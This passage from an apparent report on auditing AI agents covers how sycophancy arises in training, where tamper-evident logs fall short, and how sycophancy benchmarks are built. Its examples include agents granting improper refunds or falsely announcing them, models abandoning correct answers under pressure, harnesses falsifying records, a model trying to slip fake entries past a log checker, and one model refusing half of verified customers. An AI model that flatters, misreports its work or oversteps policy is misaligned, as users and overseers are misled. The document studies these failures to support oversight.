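The studies above added data to finished models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) instead followed sycophancy through the ordinary training of three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Their developers released a copy of each model from every major training stage, along with most of the training data. Researchers usually blame sycophancy on preference training, because people tend to favour answers that agree with them.

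Yang and colleagues ran three tests on each copy: whether it abandons a correct answer under pressure, whether it sides with the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered it in another four. The opinion test gave these results, where 50% would be neutral:

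| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The researchers also scored the training data for sycophancy. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, and measured how far each dataset lay along it. In the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Anyone working from the data alone would therefore have expected preference training to make the models more sycophantic, but that prediction was wrong in five of the nine cases.

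The largest rise in OLMo 3's opinion score, 11.7 points, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Developers release only the prompts and rewards for such stages, so Yang and colleagues had no answers to score. They found the increase only by testing the model before and after that stage.

They conclude that models acquire most of their sycophancy by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Other work also supports an early origin. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers took a sycophancy direction from a model early in pretraining and added it to a later, fully trained one, which raised the later model's sycophancy score by 16 points.

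But the case against blaming later training is weaker than Yang and colleagues suggest. They report that the models had already reached at least 85% of their final score after supervised fine-tuning, but they measure from zero, and a neutral model would score 50%. Measured from 50%, OLMo 3 had only about two-thirds of its final lean towards the user's opinion. The three models are also small, and much of their fine-tuning data was generated by larger models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences may have entered that way.

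### What data records are good for

Records of training data can help explain a behaviour once somebody has measured it. Yang and colleagues found that the datasets with the highest sycophancy scores all came from supervised fine-tuning, and that datasets built around personas tended to score high. A developer with a sycophantic model could remove those datasets, retrain and see whether the model becomes less sycophantic.

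Data policies can also suggest what to test. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misaligned answers are strongly predictable from how close a question lies to the training data in the model's internal representations. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A tester who had not seen the training data would have had no reason to ask about fishing.

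A vendor's records can also help rule out some causes of a bad trait. For instance, if they show that the vendor's synthetic data came from an unrelated model, subliminal learning becomes an unlikely explanation.

Even when a behaviour is fully explained, we still have to measure how often it occurs, because a model with a single training history can behave very differently in different kinds of situation. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far models' support for a claim shifts with the user's apparent view. On a scale where 0 means no shift, Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 in conversation and 19 when users gave it tasks that assumed a doubtful claim was true.

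### The refund vendor's policy

The shop learns from the policy that its customers' chats should stay out of the vendor's models. If the vendor follows the policy, the agent did not learn from those chats to announce false refunds, but it could have learned to do so elsewhere. For example, the vendor may have fine-tuned it on invented conversations in which every refund goes through. The agent would then have been trained on thousands of examples of "your refund has been issued" and none of an agent reporting that the payment failed.

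The shop should therefore ask which model the agent is built on, what the vendor fine-tuned it on, which model wrote any synthetic conversations, and whether the training rewarded customer satisfaction. If every training example ends in a successful refund, the shop has good reason to test payment time-outs first and to word some of the test conversations like those examples.

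## What logs can and cannot prove

The harness that runs the refund agent's tool calls also logs them. The vendor therefore controls and signs the main record of how its own product behaved. Even an honest vendor's log can be wrong, because the harness may have bugs or leave out things that matter.

### What hash chains and signatures protect

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who edits entry 500 breaks the link to entry 501. A digital signature lets an outsider confirm that the holder of a secret key signed exactly these entries.

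A hash chain alone is weak protection against the party that built it. The vendor could edit entry 500, recompute every later hash, and hand over a new chain that verifies. The usual remedy is for the vendor to regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party. A rewritten chain would then not match the deposited hashes.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades logs by their protection, from none through append-only storage and hash chains to signatures. It reports that checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay is a poor reason for not making logs tamper-evident.

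But they count integrity as one of five things an audit needs. The log must also describe each relevant action in enough detail, cover phases such as retries and approvals, contain the fields that a rule refers to, and let auditors trace who was responsible. A single missing field can make a rule uncheckable, however many events the log contains. If the refund agent's log records every call to the refund tool but not the amounts, nobody can use it to check a rule against refunds above $200.

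A seal also can't show whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If the harness writes "refund confirmed" after a payment time-out and then signs the entry, the signature will still verify, even though the refund had not been confirmed.

### Falsified records with a valid seal

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether someone who was not present at an agent's run can check the run's record. They began with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record, and none kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Fourteen either kept no durable record of a session or rewrote or deleted the record in normal operation.

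Language models did most of this code reading, but a second model from another vendor also found no framework that met the standard. The audit left out closed-source products such as Claude Code, so a commercial vendor of customer-service agents could be doing better.

Dai and colleagues had a simple harness falsify its own record while writing it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added an invented sentence, such as a report that the tests had passed. The harness's hash chain still verified on all 28 records. This was expected, because a hash chain detects changes made after a record is written, but it is a useful demonstration for buyers who assume that a "tamper-proof" log must be accurate.

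A careful reader might hope to notice such falsehoods anyway. To test this, the researchers ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks, twice each, and made altered copies of 115 of the resulting records by removing, rewriting or adding a message. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, looking at both copies side by side, could no longer reliably pick out the altered one. Three models and a panel of human volunteers then judged single records:

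| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records wrongly flagged | Records with a removed message flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 22% |
| Human panel | 36.5% | 9.6% | 35% |

These rates would be of little use to a company whose logs are mostly genuine. If 100 out of 10,000 logs were false, Claude would flag about 49 of them, along with 515 genuine ones. Gemini would flag about 85, along with more than 4,100 genuine ones. Cruder alterations would presumably be easier to spot, but a vendor trying to deceive its customers would have no reason to make them.

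The same models correctly named the fault in 74 to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with 3 to 17% when they saw only the final code. However, they claimed corroboration for 87 to 96% of the passages they cited, when only 41 to 69% rested on anything beyond the agent's own account. A reader can therefore explain a failure convincingly, and even correctly, without having checked whether the record is true.

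### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues used two programs, placed at points a harness cannot avoid. One logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged every process the agent started and every file it changed. The researchers stored both logs where the harness could not write to them.

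Software then compares the harness's record with the ledger to find omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and inventions or rewrites, which appear only in the record. This comparison found every falsehood in the 28 records that had passed the seal check.

For a stricter test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the records existed, then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5, from a vendor whose models they had not used to write the rules. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations (all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions) and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those 84, because the coding harness SWE-agent had left tool calls out of its own record. An ordinary harness can therefore produce an incomplete log without any bad intent.

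Fixing the rules in advance was important. On an earlier set of 115 pairs, the comparison caught 109 alterations but also flagged 37 clean records under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. The number of clean records flagged fell to 1 only after they had seen the records and added more exemptions.

The researchers also asked a model that knew the check's rules to get false entries past it. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text and succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. After a one-line repair, a stricter version of the check caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

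In the experiment most relevant to the refund agent, the harness changed failed software tests to passes before the results reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false results too. But the process log held each test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed all 11 false results with no false alarms in 14 control runs. A refund harness could similarly report to the model that a payment went through when it had timed out. The payment provider's ledger would reveal this, but a copy of the model's inputs would not.

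The evidence comes from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in a sandbox run entirely by one team. The ledger also misses some things, such as the content of a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model. It also depends on whoever keeps it being honest. The researchers partly addressed this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the strict test, and these matched the ledger exactly. If a vendor runs the second writer itself and no such outside copy exists, the shop still has to trust the vendor.

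### Checking one claim against several records

Zhao, whose conditions for a checkable claim led to the rewritten March refund promise, works through a similar case with invented records. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The checkable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For the claim to hold, a signed-in person must have approved a grant before each email was sent. A grant is a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment.

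The agent writes its own log, the authorization server writes the log of grants, and a mail gateway records each delivery. The verdict depends on which of these records the auditor has and how they fit together:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings contain no record of what the agent sent |
| One email on which all three logs agree | This email complied, but the claim needs a match for every other email |
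| An email that a user confirmed in the agent's chat window, with no grant in the server's complete log | Claim contradicted |
| An email with no grant in the agent's log, from an hour for which the server's log is missing | Undecidable for this email |
| A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, when the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth email, since a person may have sent it from the same account |

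The case with the chat confirmation is the least obvious, because the user may well have wanted the email to go out. But the policy requires a grant from the server, and the agent's own interface recorded that confirmation. A shop that requires a manager to approve refunds above $200 has the same problem if its only evidence of approval is a click the harness recorded. The click also might not have covered the amount the agent then paid.

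Zhao's treatment of missing records is fair to the vendor, because a lost log does not prove a violation, but it could also reward vendors for losing logs. Zhao recommends reporting the loss as a separate failing, and a buyer could go further and set a limit on missing records in the contract.

### Why a log cannot vouch for itself

The signed log with a missing email illustrates a general result that Zhao proves. Suppose the vendor's log for March contains 10,000 messages to customers and no false refund announcement. Those may be all the messages, or the agent may have sent one more, a false announcement that the harness never logged. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the extra message and "contradicted" would be wrong if it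 did not.

Signing a log doesn't reveal that a message is missing, because the omission changes neither the recorded entries nor their signature. Depositing hashes with an outsider doesn't reveal it either, since the hashes cover only what the harness wrote. Supporting a claim that no violation occurred requires an independent record that would have shown one, such as the log of a gateway that every message must pass through. Even such a record may not be enough.

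Logs can disprove a claim more easily than they can prove one. Zhao's proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents them. If the log contains a message announcing a refund, and the payment provider's complete ledger has no such refund, the claim is false even if the log omits other actions. The agent's log alone could be enough to show a breach that is visible in a single entry, such as an email to a banned address. The harness in *Hearsay* did invent entries, so the assumption can fail, but a vendor rarely gains from inventing evidence against itself.

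An agent's log still has value as evidence, because the proof concerns only certainty about every action in a period. If a harness lost 1% of messages at random, and the rest contained no false announcements, that would be good evidence that false announcements are rare. But losses are often not random. For example, a harness that crashes during payment time-outs would lose the conversations in which a false announcement is most likely.

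### What rules on logging require

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system once it is in use. The requirement will apply from the same postponed dates in 2027 and 2028 as the Act's other high-risk duties.

The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not require a second writer for the log or a test of completeness, so a provider could apparently comply with a log that only its own harness writes. As Zhao points out, a duty to keep records also does not determine which records would prove or disprove a particular claim.

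A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, requires tamper-evident audit records for agents. But according to Zhao, its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A refund log with only these fields could omit the customer and the amount.

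Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes an Evidence Sufficiency Card, which scores how much of an agent's decision somebody could reconstruct from the records. For each property *p* that a claim depends on, such as what the agent did or who authorised it, the score is:

*r*(*p*) = required pieces of evidence present in the record / pieces required

To reconstruct an action, for instance, an auditor needs the tool, its arguments, its result and the change it made. A refund log with only the tool and its arguments would score 0.5. The claim's overall score is the lowest of its property scores, so plentiful evidence about actions cannot make up for having none about permissions. This design is sensible, but the released software produces something closer to an average over twelve checks, which can hide a complete lack of evidence for one property.

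In a small demonstration on four existing sets of records, the software's scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833. None of the records preserved enough to rerun a decision under changed conditions. Cards like this could keep an auditor from wasting time on a log with too little evidence to audit. But they check only whether evidence is present, not whether it is true, so a harness that filled every field with made-up data would score very well.

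### Rules that depend on meaning

Even a complete and accurate log would leave most questions about an agent's behaviour unanswered. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural rules, which software can check from a log's fields, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. Zhao argues that rules such as "discloses no identifying information" cannot be checked this way. Even if a log records an email's recipient, no field can establish whether "the customer on Elm Street with the newborn twins" identifies somebody, because that depends on what the reader already knows.

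Sycophancy and confabulation mostly depend on meaning too. Whether praise for a business plan was flattery depends on how good the plan was, and whether a statement was invented depends on its content and on what the agent had been told. Some drift shows up in the log's fields, such as a rise in the number of refunds per day, but the agent could also become vaguer about failed payments without any field changing.

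Some behaviour is easier to check because it ends in an action. When Basta and colleagues tested whether a support agent would give in to pushy customers, software could check whether the system had confirmed the customer's identity before the agent changed the email address. Software can also do part of the check on the refund promise. Once somebody has decided that a message announces a refund, software can look for the refund in the ledger.

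If the log includes the full text of each message, it contains the material needed for that decision. People or models still have to make the judgement by applying written criteria.

### Logs as raw material for measurement

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show how much people can learn from logs by reading them this way. They studied 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. The models averaged 20.8% on the usual score, pass^5, which is the share of tasks that an agent would complete on all of five attempts.

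The logs showed that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, so agents often failed for following the policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 was 40.0%.

The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. That figure is low partly because the researchers started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks always raises the average. But they also checked each task by hand, and a team at Amazon separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which the researchers also flagged. Automated reading of the logs was less reliable. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged 12 and 9 sound ones, respectively.

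The logs also showed a difference in behaviour that was not visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often each agent granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were about the same. Thirteen tasks are not many and both models are old, but the difference would matter to a shop choosing between two such agents.

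Signed or not, these logs are better evidence than a vendor's logs from real use, because the researchers ran the harness, so the party under test did not control the record. They also had the policy, the database and the intended answer for each task, which they needed to tell an agent's mistake from a faulty test. A tester's harness can still drop entries by accident, and Kirgis and colleagues advise checking that nothing essential is missing before classifying behaviour.

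### The refund vendor's signed logs

If the signatures on the vendor's logs are valid, the shop knows it has the entries the vendor signed. It can learn much more by comparing those entries with its own chat records and the payment provider's ledger, neither of which the vendor writes.

Suppose the chat system has 50,000 conversations for March and the vendor's log has 49,940. The shop should look at when the missing 60 happened. If they cluster around payment time-outs, any rate of false announcements calculated from the vendor's log alone would probably be too low.

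The shop can then check the ledger for each refund announced in the chat system. If 30 messages had no matching refund when the agent sent them, the vendor's promise is false, and the shop has 30 customers to contact. If they all had a match and the chat system captured every message, the promise held for March.

When a promised refund didn't go through, the vendor's log can help explain why. It may show that the harness passed the time-out error to the model, which announced the refund anyway. Or it may show that the error never reached the model, in which case the vendor has to repair the harness. The harness also wrote this part of the log, so the shop should ask the vendor for the model provider's copy of the request to check this.

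## Measuring sycophancy

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got past the company's checks. The update did well in automated tests on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were positive. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.

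The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured approval, which flattery tends to win. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI then announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to try new versions on volunteers first. But researchers have made very different choices about what a sycophancy test should count.

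### The pushback test

In the most common test, the tester asks a question with a known answer and records the model's reply. The tester then objects without giving evidence, asks again, and checks whether the answer has changed. A regressive flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and a progressive flip is the reverse.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly at first. After the objections, it abandons 14 of those 70 answers and corrects 12 of the 30 wrong ones. It has changed 26 answers, so its flip rate is 26%. Its regressive rate is 14/70, or 20%, and its progressive rate is 12/30, or 40%. An invented second model shows why a tester should report all three:

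| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 14 of 70 (20%) | 2 of 70 (3%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 12 of 30 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| All answers changed | 26% | 26% |
| Accuracy after the objections | 68% | 92% |

Both models have the same flip rate, but Model B mostly changes its mind when it should.

Basta and colleagues, whose support agent appeared earlier, combine the regressive and progressive rates using signal detection theory. This separates how well a model tells a valid objection from a bad one and how ready it is to give way at all. Let *H* be the share of objections the model accepts when the user is right and *F* the share it accepts when the user is wrong. Then:

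*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means a stronger bias against giving way. Models A and B both have a *c* of about 0.5, so their bias is similar, but B is much better at distinguishing who is right, with a *d′* of 2.74 compared with 0.59 for A.

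Of the seven real models in the study, the two GPT-6 models had a *d′* of 1.5 to 1.8 when users applied pressure. DeepSeek and the three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way so often that the researchers could not estimate its *d′* reliably. When the user cited a textbook that the model couldn't look up, five models gave way more readily and four became worse at discriminating. Stronger wording made little difference.

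The researchers also told three of the models to change an answer only if the change survived a fresh check. When a user falsely claimed authority, Llama's rate of giving way fell from 97% to 11%. But when the user was right, it fell from 99% to 38%. A test that counted only regressive flips would have recorded a great success. (The right and wrong answers came from different questions, which may have differed in difficulty, so *d′* is specific to the questions used.)

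### Wording and sampling

SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, reports more sycophancy when an objection comes before the model has answered than when it comes after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a flaw in this comparison. At the two mildest of SycEval's four levels of objection, the early and late versions differ in more than timing, because the early version names an alternative answer while the late version only asks something like "I think you are wrong are you sure?"

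To separate the two, Gupta and colleagues wrote a late objection that does name an answer. They measured the follow rate, the share of replies that end up matching the user's assertion. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
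| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer raised the follow rate in all five conditions, by as much as 49.5 points for the mildest objection to Llama's free-text answers. With naming held equal, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five conditions. Some of the naming effect is unsurprising, since a model changing its answer has to find an alternative itself if the user doesn't supply one, but the effect is still strikingly large. Qwen2.5-3B gave up 18.5% of its correct answers when the late objection named no alternative and 43.5% when it named one.

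Benchmarks add an instruction to answer concisely to make grading easier, and even its placement can affect the result. SycEval puts it in the objection. When the researchers moved the same words into the original question, Llama's regressive rate in free text fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while Qwen3-4B's overall rate of giving way hardly changed. The audit covers only small open models, so effects of this size may not occur in larger ones. The flaw in the timing comparison applies to larger models too, because it is in the wording of the test.

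A tester also needs to ask each question more than once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, a model gives roughly its most likely reply every time. A model that gives way in 20% of ordinary replies to each question will most likely stand firm in any one reply, so a test at temperature 0 would measure a rate of 0%. Gupta and colleagues therefore drew 20 replies per question at temperature 0.7.

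Sampling one random reply per question would give the right overall rate on average, but it could not distinguish a model that gives in one time in five on every question from one that always gives in on a fifth of the questions. In the second case, the developer could look for what those questions have in common.

### What a sycophancy score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. A model may change its answer because it favors answers that please the user, but it may also be uncertain or unable to work out the answer.

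Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put 200 questions to eight models and then pushed a particular answer for three turns. By the end, the models had adopted that answer in 1.3% of conversations about plain facts, 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles and 77.0% of those about personal choices. The kind of question explained far more of the variation than the model did. The user's tactics explained almost none, and emotional appeals and fallacies worked no better than plain repetition.

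A benchmark's designers can therefore greatly change the score by choosing different questions. With these averages, a test with 90% plain facts and 10% personal choices would give a sycophancy rate of about 9%, while reversing the proportions would give the same models a rate of about 69%.

The logic puzzle results suggest that models often gave way because they couldn't solve the puzzle. The researchers checked whether each model could solve a puzzle before anyone pushed back. On the hard puzzles, models gave way in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5% when they could. When two of the models ran again at their maximum reasoning setting, neither gave way on any hard puzzle. Deferring to a confident user on a problem one can't solve is not obviously a fault, although the model should admit that it hasn't checked the answer.

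The 77% for personal choices is also hard to interpret. These questions have no correct answer, and supporting someone's decision about their own life can be ordinary politeness. It becomes sycophancy when the model has good reason for concern and does not mention it, but counting endorsements does not reveal when this happens.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a reply is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the model moves towards it, and the model's independent judgement suffers as a result. For example, a customer might tell the refund agent that an order is still within the return period. The agent would meet all three conditions if it proceeded as if this were true without checking the date, but not if it checked the date and agreed.

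### Flattery and self-image

The pushback test measures sycophancy only about claims, so it misses a model that praises a bad poem or takes the user's side in a family quarrel. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours studied by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and whether they are explicit or implicit. Forty-four papers covered explicit agreement with a user's checkable error, but only one covered implicit deference to a user's abilities or status, such as lowering the standard for feedback without saying so.

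ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, measures what they call social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of a user's self-image. It covers emotional validation, indirect language, acceptance of the user's framing, and moral endorsement of the user's actions. Advice about a quarrel has no agreed correct answer, so ELEPHANT uses human replies as a baseline. To use invented figures, if people validated the feelings of the person asking in 20% of their replies and a model did so in 70%, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

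This is a sensible way to measure excess without an answer key, but the gap can have causes other than sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) points out that models and people also differ in their moral judgements, so the gap may reflect that broader difference. It also depends on which people the model is compared with. Strangers on an internet forum are often blunter than a professional, so a model could express sympathy more often than they do without being sycophantic.

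The two benchmarks can also give opposite results. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Different versions of Gemini could explain some of this, but Ye and colleagues reasonably attribute it to the benchmarks measuring different behaviours. A vendor could truthfully advertise only the more favourable result.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. While 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they often disagreed about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.96 for the average of the whole group. The experts rated giving up a correct answer after pushback as the most sycophantic behaviour. They also rated unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but rated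 implicit behaviours towards the person, such as a deferential tone, close to neutral.

A buyer who asks whether an agent is sycophantic is asking several questions. Better questions about the refund agent are whether it grants refunds against the rules when customers insist, and whether it confirms what they say without checking.

### Longer conversations

Most pushback tests end after one or a few objections. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who is confidently wrong and argues for up to 25 turns, fitting each objection to the last reply. A judge model scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 down to 0, where 0 is a collapse: the model asserts the user's false claim as its own. There were 100 questions built on a false premise and 100 built on a stereotype. The table shows the share of conversations that had collapsed by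 a given turn:

| Model | False premise, turn 5 | False premise, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-premise figures include the 2 to 8% of questions on which these models did not state the correct position in their first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which could have raised or lowered its own score. It agreed with a human reader on 88 of 100 sampled replies, so the rates need correcting for the judge's errors.

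Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy under sustained pressure. This is true if the question is whether a model will ever give way. But these rates are cumulative, so they can't fall as a conversation gets longer, and they don't show that each further objection is more effective. On false premises, later objections seem to be less effective against Claude. It gave way on 42 questions by turn 5 and on 20 of the remaining 58 in the next five turns, but on only 2 of the 28 that remained before the last five. Those questions may simply be ones where Claude was more confident. Basta and colleagues likewise found that models were almost always most likely to give way at the first objection.

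SPINE is best read as a stress test. Few customers would argue with a refund agent for 25 turns, though someone trying to get money dishonestly might.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tried to make the conversations more realistic. A simulated user sends five messages, following a plan but reacting to the replies. The benchmark has 500 scenarios and scores sycophancy separately from how well the model responds to the user's feelings and choices. In one example, a team lead is angry about a colleague's missed deadline and believes the delay was deliberate. A good reply would acknowledge the anger and explain that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. A test that counts any sympathy as sycophancy would penalise that reply.

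With separate scores, a developer can see whether reducing sycophancy makes a model respond worse to users' feelings. Pulipaka and colleagues gave eight models a system prompt that told them to put accuracy first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its rate of failing to respond properly to users' feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, the first rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and the second rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth avoided most of this increase in the four models that received it. However, the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

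The failure rates probably overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers built each scenario in two versions and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. Choosing hard cases this way is fine for comparing prompts, but it is unfair to DeepSeek, which was one of the eight models tested.

### Degrees of agreement

A model can shift its answer towards the user's view without changing sides. If a manager is sure a deal will close, an assistant that expects it to fail might say there is still hope. A pushback test would probably record no flip. The Pander Score, by Botas and colleagues, is a continuous measure designed to capture such shifts.

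The researchers wrote 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, with users who ranged from sceptical to convinced. Judge models read each prompt and each reply and estimated the probability that the writer seemed to give the claim. For each claim, the researchers then fitted a line:

logit(*c*) = α + β logit(*v*)

In this equation, *v* is the probability the user seems to assign to a claim, *c* is the probability expressed in the reply, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The intercept α accounts for differences in plausibility between claims. The slope β measures how much the probability in the reply shifts when the user's does, and the Pander Score is 100 times the average slope.

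Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 50% when the user seems undecided. If the user seems 90% sure, a model with a score of 0 still gives 50%. A model with a score of 20 moves to about 61%, and one with a score of 70 moves to about 82%. The researchers screened out prompts that contained new evidence, because a model should change its estimate in response to evidence.

In August 2026, current flagship models scored from about 0 to 28 in conversation, and from 17 to 70 when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. All 18 models in the study scored higher on tasks than in conversation. This matters for agents, which mostly receive tasks. In one of the researchers' examples, a doctor asserts that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. The model could write the report and still flag the doubtful premise.

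The score has a few weaknesses. A model that never changed its position, even when given good evidence, would score very well. The exact numbers also depend on the judge. When the two main judges each scored alone, their task scores for the same model differed by 6 to 34 points, although the ranking of models was stable. Each test is also only a single message and reply, with no tools.

### Agents that can act

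Jittham's study of August 2026 is weak evidence about agents, partly because its models are old and had no tools. Its main measure is how often models judged a hotel review to be truthful, and that rate rose after the user contradicted them. The text gives an average rise of 12.8 points, but the six models' figures in its table average 11.2.

More seriously, a rise in "truthful" verdicts doesn't measure agreement with the user. The user contradicted every verdict, so a model that always agreed would have reversed all of them. GPT-4.1 initially called 92.5% of reviews truthful, and reversing every verdict would have lowered that share to 7.5%. Instead, it rose to 96.5%. The study also reports that 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. Those changes should have cut accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported drop is 6.3 points. Pressure may well have made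 these models less accurate, but the size of the effect is unclear.

The support-agent experiment by Basta and colleagues is much stronger evidence, because it scored actions. It also included customers who had passed the identity check and were entitled to change their email address. Five of the seven models made the change for at least 98% of these customers and never made it for an unverified customer. Ministral 8B broke the rule in only 1.3% of conversations with unverified customers, but it also refused 50.4% of verified customers.

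Llama was one of the five models that never broke the rule, so a pushback score from chat is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The clear policy and the system's message about verification probably helped by giving the agent something definite to rely on. However, every test conversation ran at temperature 0, so these models could still break the rule occasionally in ordinary use.

The shop could test the refund agent in the same way. A simulated customer says that a colleague has already confirmed the refund and demands that the agent confirm it too. The payment ledger shows the refund in only half the conversations. A control group of customers only asks whether the refund has gone through. Suppose the agent wrongly confirms a missing refund in 1% of the control conversations and 6% of those with pressure. The pressure would account for the extra 5 points, and the 1% would need another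 explanation.

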